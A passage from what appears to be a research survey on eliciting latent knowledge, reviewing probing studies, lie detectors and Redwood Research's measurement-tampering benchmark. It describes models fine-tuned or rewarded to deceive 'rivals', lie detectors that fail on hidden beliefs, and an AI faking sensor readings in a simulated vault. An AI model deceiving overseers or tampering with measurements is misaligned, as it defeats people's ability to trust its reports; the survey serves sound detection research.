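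The table shows their results when the word to predict was visible in the input. In this setting, BERT got 94% right before any removal. Dependency labels name a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and entity labels mark names, such as those of people and places.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
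|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entity label | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe for the start of a phrase is 26 points more accurate than guessing, but removing this information does not reduce BERT's accuracy. A probe for entity labels is only 7 points more accurate than guessing, yet removing that information reduces BERT's accuracy by 11 points. So a property that is easy to decode may contribute nothing to the output, at least from that layer onwards.

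The row for dependency labels is much weaker evidence. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 directions destroys almost everything. When the word was hidden, removing dependency labels and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but by their own rule the hidden-word result gives no evidence for it. They also report almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property, though six properties are too few to establish much about that relationship.

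In a separate test of whether they had removed more than they intended, they gave BERT the correct labels as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97% with the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% with dependency labels, so removing the dependency information had probably removed other information too.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes restore what was removed. When the researchers removed the 12 tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So if an owner erased the diamond's location from one layer of the predictor and the video didn't change, the owner couldn't conclude that the predictor doesn't use the location. Finding no effect at the last layer doesn't rule out use in other layers either. When the word was hidden, information about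 phrase boundaries did matter in BERT's middle layers.

### ARC's signs of knowledge

ARC needs a notion of knowledge to decide whether a counterexample is fair. Suppose a reporter gives answer $A$ to a question, and the breaker claims that the predictor knew $A'$ was better. Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would make the claim compelling:

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, $Z$, both here and in the training examples.
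2. $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers.
3. $Z$ has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The AI understands how people talk about $Z$, and would answer correctly where people can estimate $Z$ if this lowered its loss.
5. $Z$ matters to the task, so that different outputs would have been best if $Z$ had been different.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with $Z$, and this correlation causes the AI's loss to be lower.
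7. On this particular input, the AI's output has a much lower loss in the real world than it would have if $A$ were the better answer, and this is because of the same feature.

They don't offer these as necessary conditions and don't know how to test them in an arbitrary network, so people ultimately decide by judgment.

The sixth criterion excludes a lot of what probes find. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, the network encoded whether the random letter "c" was present, but this didn't lower the loss because the letter had nothing to do with the task. By contrast, a predictor forecasting video from a blocked camera does better if one of its features tracks the screen in front of the lens. If that feature stopped tracking the screen, the predictor would forecast an empty pedestal where the camera shows a diamond.

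The word "robustly" also matters, because in easy episodes a feature for what people believe about the diamond is perfectly correlated with where the diamond is. The correlation breaks when a thief deceives people, so by this criterion the belief feature doesn't count as knowledge of the diamond's location. Observing the difference requires an episode in which people are wrong.

### Use on average and use on one input

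Amnesic probing measures an average. Let $M_{\neg Z}$ be the model after the researchers have removed property $Z$, let $o$ be the correct output for input $x$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. Setting aside the comparison with random directions, the model uses $Z$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(M_{\neg Z}(x), o)\big] > \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(M(x), o)\big]$$

This average can hide large differences between inputs. When the word was hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. On nouns, accuracy fell only from 43% to 34%, and removing random directions instead caused nearly half as large a fall.

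A test of average accuracy can also miss a use that is vital but rare. Suppose the predictor depends on its screen feature in one episode in 1,000, and erasing the feature spoils all those predictions and no others. Accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points. Removing 22 random directions from BERT lowered accuracy by 0.14 points, so the screen feature could easily appear unused.

ARC's seventh criterion concerns the single input that the owner is asking about. If $o_{A'}$ is what the camera shows in the real world and $o_A$ is what it would show if $A$ were the better answer, the criterion requires

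$$\ell(M(x), o_{A'}) \ll \ell(M(x), o_A)$$

and requires that the feature from the sixth criterion be responsible. Giulianelli and colleagues' method comes closer to this than an average does, because it can test a single sentence. But they changed the activations and watched the output, while ARC's criterion keeps the output and imagines a different world.

It isn't obvious which different world to imagine. Suppose the owner asks whether anything is blocking the camera. If the theft had happened without the screen, the video would have shown the thief taking the diamond, and the predictor's forecast of a diamond on its pedestal would have been badly wrong, so the criterion is met. If the owner asks instead whether the diamond is there, we can imagine that someone put it back behind the screen. The camera would show the same picture and the forecast would be equally good, so the criterion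 isn't met, even though the predictor may have traced the diamond to the thief's bag.

Perfect tampering will often have this effect, because it makes the video independent of what the owner cares about. Since ARC's criteria aren't necessary conditions, this doesn't prove that the predictor is ignorant. But it makes the predictor's knowledge of the diamond harder to establish than its knowledge of the screen, which is a reason to ask about the camera as well as the diamond.

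### Four conditions for a belief

Philosophers have tried to state what a representation must do to count as a belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) began by testing two methods that were supposed to read beliefs from language models. They rebuilt both on Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA.

A probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell has three hidden layers and learns from statements labelled true or false. After training on other subjects, it got 81 to 83% of scientific facts right, depending on the layer it read. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it got 37 to 41%, which is worse than chance. A probe that ignored the negation completely would have got about 18%, so this one seems to have partly ignored it. Adding 550 negated statements about companies and the original scientific facts to the training data raised its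 accuracy on negated facts only to 53 to 60%.

The other was Burns's method, which needs no labels and looks for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation. The probes satisfied this condition almost perfectly, yet their accuracy was between 50 and 57%. They had mostly learned to detect negation, as their average output at the last layer was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones.

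Better training data could fix these particular failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that it can't entirely fix. To train a probe on truth, researchers need statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes. Among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that are "true and commonly believed", or that scientists accept.

They add that a probe's output could be accurate without being the model's belief. If an uncle is nearly always wrong about the stock market, reversing his predictions gives excellent forecasts. But those forecasts aren't his beliefs, because he buys and sells according to his original predictions. One has to look at how he behaves to tell which predictions he believes. A probe trained on true labels could likewise reverse a feature that the model uses without reversing it.

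In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. This is partly a practical choice. A model could have reasonable but false beliefs if its training data was misleading, but researchers would find it hard to work out what those beliefs would be. True beliefs also help explain why the model performs well.

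*Coherence* requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should work for combinations of sentences as well as simple ones. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the representation should mark "the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even" as true.

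*Uniformity* requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Without it, nobody could apply a probe to a subject where the answers are unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, where the direction for truth seemed to differ between statements about cities and the negations of those statements. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the practical meaning of this condition to change as researchers get better at finding features.

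*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when it produces its output, so a causal effect alone is not enough. For example, if researchers shift a representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

For grammar, such tests are fairly easy to design. If someone changes a model's internal representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Tests for beliefs are harder to design because a belief's effect depends on the model's other goals. Honest and deceptive models both benefit from true beliefs but will say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers don't yet understand how language models work overall well enough to test whether a model uses a belief across many tasks.

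### Objections to belief, and later measurements

Some researchers doubt that language models can have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words follow others, and so has no notion of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them pass on those genes. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text.

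This reply shows that a model *could* have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann leave it to experiment whether any model does. But the reply is at least as good an argument that a model could represent other people's beliefs. People write what they believe, so tracking common opinion helps a model predict human writing more directly than tracking the truth behind it does.

Friedl and colleagues cite the 2024 conditions when they warn that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs. Their definition of honesty depends on such beliefs, because it involves comparing an answer with the AI's own model of the world. If no representation in a network functions as a belief, there is nothing to compare the answer with.

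Later experiments give some support to describing models as having beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy, treats a model as believing something if it answers related questions consistently. It finds that larger models pass this test more often. But consistency doesn't show that the belief is the model's own, because a model that always repeats common opinion would also be consistent.

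*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to models' own answers. The probes' output could differ from the truth, but it predicted whether a model would take back an answer. If the probes detect the model's own judgment, that would help explain why truth probes often do badly on new material. It would also make them useful for ELK, because an honest reporter should report the model's beliefs even when they are mistaken.

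Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs contradicted what they said. Cooney verified these beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks. On models that merely followed a prompt to lie, all four detectors improved as the models became more capable. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because Cooney used such reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

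Berger's (2026) *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* adds that some models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. This is a serious objection to using truth probes to catch every kind of deception. It matters less for a reporter, which has to answer the owner's question directly rather than only check the model's statements for falsehoods.

### Truth, human belief and use

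Evidence that a model uses the information a probe reads can rule out a probe that relies on unused information, but it may not rule out one that reports what a human believes. If the SmartVault's camera films a guard as well as the pedestal, the predictor needs information about the guard's beliefs to forecast when the alarm will sound, and about the diamond's real location to forecast whether the thief's bag will bulge. Erasing either kind of information would make the predicted video less accurate.

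The other three of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't separate truth from human belief either. A representation of what a well-informed person would believe is accurate on settled questions. It can be as coherent as that person's beliefs, and a single direction could encode it for every topic.

If training rewarded answers that people found convincing, evidence that a model uses a feature could even favour the wrong candidate. Suppose researchers ask such a model whether a statement is true, shift one of its features, and see whether the answer flips. Shifting the feature for what people believe may affect the answer more than shifting the feature for truth.

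Role-play shows the problem clearly, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist has to rely on the character's beliefs to decide what to write. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who deny established facts. They tested whether eight existing probes would still flag the falsehoods or would track the character's beliefs instead. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers came from the same character.

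Amnesic probing has a further difficulty when truth and belief always agree in the labelled data. Take again the simple representation

$$h = t\,D\,u + b\,B\,v + \epsilon$$

where $D$ again stands for the truth about the diamond, $B$ for what a person would believe, and $u$ and $v$ for the perpendicular directions that encode them. The most accurate probe on easy scenes uses the direction $t\,u + b\,v$. After the owner removes it, the only direction left in the plane of $u$ and $v$ is $b\,u - t\,v$, and

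$$(b\,u - t\,v) \cdot h = t\,b\,(D - B) + \text{noise}$$

In every easy scene $D = B$, so this is only noise. No linear probe can recover the labels any more, and the procedure stops after one round. The owner has removed a mixture of truth and belief. If the predicted video gets worse, the predictor was using at least one of them, but the owner can't tell which. Giving the correct labels back doesn't help, because in easy scenes the same labels restore both.

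Herrmann and Levinstein's full condition, which includes a "role appropriate for belief", could in principle separate a model's own belief about the diamond from its representation of the guard's belief. The model's own belief should affect its forecasts of everything that depends on the diamond, while its representation of the guard's belief should affect only its forecasts of what the guard does and what follows from that. To apply this test, the owner must be able to change one without changing the other, which requires already having a separate direction for each.

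ARC's criteria concern what the predictor knows, so meeting them doesn't establish what a probe reads. A predictor could meet all seven criteria for knowing that a screen is in front of the lens while a probe on the same activations reports what the guard believes. The owner can find out whether a given probe reads the predictor's knowledge or the guard's belief only by testing it where the two differ.

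## Experiments that set truth against a person's belief

Researchers can test a probe where truth and belief differ only if they know the truth themselves, so they can't use the cases that worry ARC most. Instead they invent a believer whose mistakes they can recognize. Since 2023 that believer has been a character in a prompt, a name that makes a model answer wrongly, or a rival the model is supposed to deceive.

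### Searching for consistent answers

The method that set off much of this work had no believer in its original tests. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read true answers from a model without labels, because human labels contain human mistakes. They called the method *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It is the one that Levinstein and Herrmann later found detecting negation. It has four steps:

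1. Write out each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Call the two texts $x^+$ and $x^-$.
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each vector into a probability $p$ that the text is true, by minimizing

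$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The left-hand term penalizes a probe if its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't add up to one. A probe could avoid that penalty by always answering 0.5, so the right-hand term penalizes uncertain answers. With 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the loss is 0.01 plus 0.04. The loss is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and zero if one is 1 and the other is 0.

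The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so their evaluation used one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to get that bit without labels.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, among others. One model had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, while direct prompting averaged 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made the models choose each answer equally often. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

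In the test closest to ELK, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to have kept tracking the truth as the output got worse, though they note in a footnote that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the prefix may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

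The datasets used to test CCS include nobody who is consistently wrong. The correct answer to a film-review question is also what a sensible reader would say, so a probe for the truth and a probe for that reader's answer would have scored about the same. Burns and colleagues knew of no way to test CCS on models that lie, and they distinguish their empirical question from ARC's worst case.

### Alice's opinion

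*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* supplied the missing believer, after a proof that the loss can't tell a believer from the truth. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$, and define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. This holds whether the rule $h$ is the truth, a person's opinion or a coin toss.

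A second theorem starts from any probe, however imperfect. On each question where its answer differs from the one you want, replace both probabilities $p$ with $1-p$. The sum is exactly as far from one as before, and the probe now gives whatever answers you chose. (The original indecision term changes under this swap, so the proof uses a symmetrical version of it.)

These theorems show that arbitrary probes with equally low loss exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS and two other label-free methods find in practice. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" vectors vary most. The other method sorts the same differences into two clusters.

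The first experiment used Chinchilla and film reviews. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and clustering sorted the reviews by the random word, as did many of the CCS probes, some of which identified the word with 100% accuracy.

The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods recovered Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

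These probes may have detected a repeated word rather than an opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, because each prompt contained Alice's verdict followed by the answer under test. That explanation doesn't fit another of their tests, in which Alice gives no verdict on the text. The task was to name a text's topic, and worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer on companies and the right one on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and clustering stayed accurate, so the evidence that a method can pick up an unstated opinion comes from about half of the CCS runs.

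In the review test, Alice was right about half the time, so a probe that tracked her belief would match the truth only about half the time. But CCS was trained without labels, so its training didn't specify which of the two it should track. An ordinary linear probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments. Those labels covered the reviews that Alice got wrong, whereas the SmartVault's owner has no correct labels for the cases the owner gets wrong.

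Canavan and colleagues tried the same idea on Llama 3.1, using arithmetic word problems. Each problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. For most methods, extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because these features are less prominent in the activations. The character's agreement also lowered the accuracy of a probe trained on labels from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. That probe is the closest to what the vault's owner could train, since its labels cover only cases that anyone can check.

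The owner would also have few examples of theft to learn from. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were harmless computer commands, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at detecting malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

Attempts to repair label-free probing have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each one separately, to remove any distracting feature that separates them. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their data, and their conclusions did not change. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method that searches for labels that are consistent and easy for a model to predict from one another. The method did no better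 than guessing when the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, because the model did not associate the sun with good poems.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make mistakes instead of only prompting them to. They fine-tuned each of eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. When a prompt named Alice (the truthful character here), the model learned to answer correctly. When it named Bob, the model learned to follow a plausible but wrong rule. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model had to say yes for Bob if the city lay east of Greenwich. For sums, it had to accept the result whose first digit was one too high.

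Mallen and colleagues labeled the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" (questions about large cities, for example) and the hardest quarter "hard" (questions about small towns). They trained linear probes in some contexts and tested them in others. They measured success by how much of a gap in AUROC each probe recovered. The gap ran from the score of a probe that had learned Bob's answers up to the score of a probe with correct labels in Alice's contexts.

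| Training examples | Test examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Bob's | The best method recovered 89% of the gap |
| Bob's, with Bob's answers as labels | Alice's | The probes did not switch to following the model's output |
| Alice's easy ones | Alice's hard ones | Slightly worse than without the limit to easy examples |
| Alice's easy ones | Bob's hard ones | The best method recovered 75% of the gap |
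| All of them, without labels | Bob's hard ones | CCS recovered 15% and PCA 36% |

The fourth row matters most for ELK. On Bob's hard questions, the best probe scored 0.79, in a gap that ran from 0.53 to 0.87. It needed labels only for easy questions that the model answered truthfully, which the vault's owner could supply. This is the most encouraging result of its kind, but Bob is an easier test for a probe than the human simulator.

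New York is in the northern hemisphere and west of Greenwich, so Bob's rule gets it wrong. It is also a large city, which makes the question easy. A probe that always read Bob's answer would contradict the correct label for New York during training, so the training labels already separated truth from Bob's belief. A human simulator, by contrast, agrees with every label the human can provide. The labels did not determine whether a probe would read the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two agree whenever the prompt names Alice. Mallen and colleagues note this ambiguity, and their result shows that a probe can track the truth rather than the model's output. That would bear more directly on ELK if the developers had trained the model to imitate people, since its output would then be close to what people believe.

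The result also depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on data like the training data. Applying this rule requires no labels from Bob's contexts, but they adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers do better in those contexts.

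CCS did much better when it trained only on Alice's easy examples, recovering 54% of the gap instead of 15%. Adding unlabelled examples from Bob's contexts increased the number of features CCS could detect but gave it no way to choose among them, much as in the tests with Alice's opinion of films. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS gains nothing from working without labels. Its advantage was that its predictions rarely followed the model's output.

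They also built a simple version of ARC's anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of the probes on all layers for Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions that produced an unusual combination of outputs. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The questions to be flagged were exactly those that named Bob, so the name itself may have helped. The name probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the scores were lower, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, on three datasets where the models behaved similarly for both names.

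### Labels that coincide

Probes on late layers sometimes failed in the quirky models. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which they fail almost completely, and traced the failure to the training labels. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit if the person asking is an ally, and the opposite if the person is a rival. The prompt also sets a new code on every trial, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so a given output letter doesn't always mean the same bit.

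The answer prescribed for a rival is what a trusting rival would come to believe, so it stands in for human belief. A truth probe fitted on allies alone and a "prescribed answer" probe fitted on allies alone are the same probe, because the labels are identical on every trial. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the labels are exact opposites, and for any fitted probe

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

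A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of truth therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compared probes fitted only on trials with allies to probes fitted on trials with both allies and rivals, and scored all of them at the last layer on held-out trials with rivals. Some of the models had learned to deceive rivals through reward, and others were only instructed to.

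| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, fitted on allies | Truth AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

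The earlier two-signal model suggests how this could happen, if the prescribed answer takes the place of human belief. A probe fitted on allies mixes the two signals, and it ranks rivals backwards wherever the network encodes the prescribed answer more strongly than the truth. The prescribed answer should be stronger near the output, and the probes fitted on allies did rank rivals perfectly at some earlier layers before reversing at later ones. If half of the training trials involve rivals, the prescribed answer no longer predicts the bit, and the most accurate probe ignores it. Jayabahu's argument assumes only that both readings fit the labels, and doesn't require the network to have two separate signals.

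A probe can succeed despite aliasing. Mistral had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probe fitted on allies still read the truth. A score near zero also doesn't show that the truth is hidden or missing in a model, since a probe with the right training data could read it in these models.

Probes fitted on both kinds of trial pose a problem for ELK because their training required the true bit for trials in which the model was deceiving someone. Jayabahu acknowledges that developers may have no such examples for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. Reversing the scores of a probe fitted on allies would correct its answers about rivals but make its answers about allies wrong, so it would help only someone who already knew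 when the model was deceiving.

The prompt stated the bit, so a probe might also have read a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work the bit out by comparing the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it read something the network had computed. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in that version. The perfect scores also don't show that the models used what the probes found. When Jayabahu pushed the rewarded Gemma's activations along the probe's direction, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful.

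### Different prompts, different directions

Even without any reward for deception, the wording of a prompt can determine whether a probe tracks the truth or its opposite. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 wordings of the instruction for handling rivals, fitting a new probe on allies for each. These probes' truth AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under a fifteenth wording and not refitted, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Under one wording, the new probe and the fixed probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same rivals.

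Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this dependence for a different property, whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for this by averaging the activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on ordinary prompts to get a direction. Noël wrote six announcements and six ordinary framings, paired them in all 36 ways, and put the same task text inside each. Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

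Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between this supposed awareness and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framing. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding framings would have improved the comparison more than adding test questions, which would barely have helped.

Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. Scrambling the labels before computing the direction produces a direction with no information about testing, yet such directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the scores in an earlier study. This kind of control catches scores that depend little on the property, but it would miss a direction that tracked the announcement's wording. With only one framing, the wording coincides with the label in every example, so the concept is again aliased with the phrase a researcher chose for it.

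Noël's study doesn't include a mistaken person, and it doesn't establish that truth directions vary as much. But researchers build some truth directions by the same subtraction, and there are signs of similar problems. On Mistral, using at least ten prompt templates instead of one cut the average share of the gap recovered by Mallen and colleagues' methods from 63% to 41%, and the share recovered by CCS from 67% to zero. Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally made label-free probes more accurate, though that instruction shouldn't change the model's knowledge.

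One remedy is to train a truth probe in several contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tried this on Gemma 3 with questions whose answers they knew. A probe trained on plain questions gave reversed readings after a user declared it "opposite day" and the model had answered a few questions backwards. They added opposite-day examples to the training set, labelled with the factual answers. The vault's owner could do the same with questions easy enough to label.

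The improved probe still failed in conversations it hadn't been trained on. In one, the model had come to describe itself as a god while discussing chakras. The probe's readings stayed roughly right on general science but reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. When a script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth with the side the model was playing. The beliefs in these tests are those of the role the model plays, and training on opposite day had separated truth from only one such role. Ordinary science fiction stories, which the model told as fiction, changed the readings much less.

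More capable models may represent truth more uniformly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, a test that earlier probes had failed. The probes failed on all six topics with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and succeeded on all six with the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, though success meant only an AUROC above 0.5. A probe that tracked common opinion instead of truth could also pass this test, because people who believe a statement generally reject its negation.

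Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from a person's belief by using beliefs that people once held. They had Llama 3.3 play historical characters such as Darwin, and applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. Some test statements were falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether. Others were falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Training the probes required labels only for settled facts, and the training set included no examples in which truth conflicted with a character's belief.

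Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, even though the model said what Darwin would have said. That is better than the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw, and the difference may come from the models, the topics or the way each group induced a role. But the false beliefs, which many people once held, still scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning, and most of that score was presumably there beforehand.

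## Experiments with concealed facts and tampered measurements

The thief in the SmartVault fools the owner by fooling a camera. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a laboratory version of this situation, with sensors that can give false readings and a network that predicts the readings. They define *measurement tampering* as an AI manipulating several measurements to make an outcome look good when it isn't. The researchers, from Redwood Research, wrote the tampering themselves instead of waiting for an AI to attempt it, so they always knew the true outcome.

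### A vault written in Python

The vault is a Python list that initially contains an object called Diamond. Each example is a short program in which a "protector" and then a "robber" act on the vault. They may remove an item, add a decoy or change how the vault reports its contents. The program ends with three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". If the robber takes the diamond but all three measurements still indicate one, the example is a *fake positive*. If all three indicate a diamond and it is there, the example is a *real positive*.

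Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones for these actions. Programs built only from easy templates form the *trusted set*, in which the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted set* also draws on the hard templates. The two sets stand for the episodes that the SmartVault's owner can follow and those that the owner can't.

| Set | Measurements | Diamond | Training examples |
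|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | All positive | There | 2,500 |
| Trusted | All negative | Gone | 2,500 |
| Untrusted | All positive | There | 8,000 |
| Untrusted | All positive | Gone | 2,000 |
| Untrusted | All negative | Gone | 7,000 |
| Untrusted | Mixed | Almost always gone | 3,000 |

The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter code model to predict the measurements in both sets. They then tried to turn this predictor into a detector that ranks real positives above fake ones, without using ground-truth labels for any untrusted example. The human simulator's counterpart here is a classifier that predicts whether all three measurements will be positive. It is right about every trusted example but cannot tell real positives from fakes.

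### Learning from tampering that failed

An obvious method is to fit a linear probe to the predictor's activations on the trusted examples and hope that it generalizes. Roger and colleagues also tried several that use the untrusted set, and four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. These were the main candidates:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with mixed measurements. It reached an AUROC of 0.93.
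- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fakes will look stranger than real ones. It reached 0.91.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction that separates all-positive examples from the rest of the untrusted set, then fits a probe to the trusted labels.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole network, but leaves out the untrusted all-positive examples when it teaches the overall verdict. It reached 0.89.

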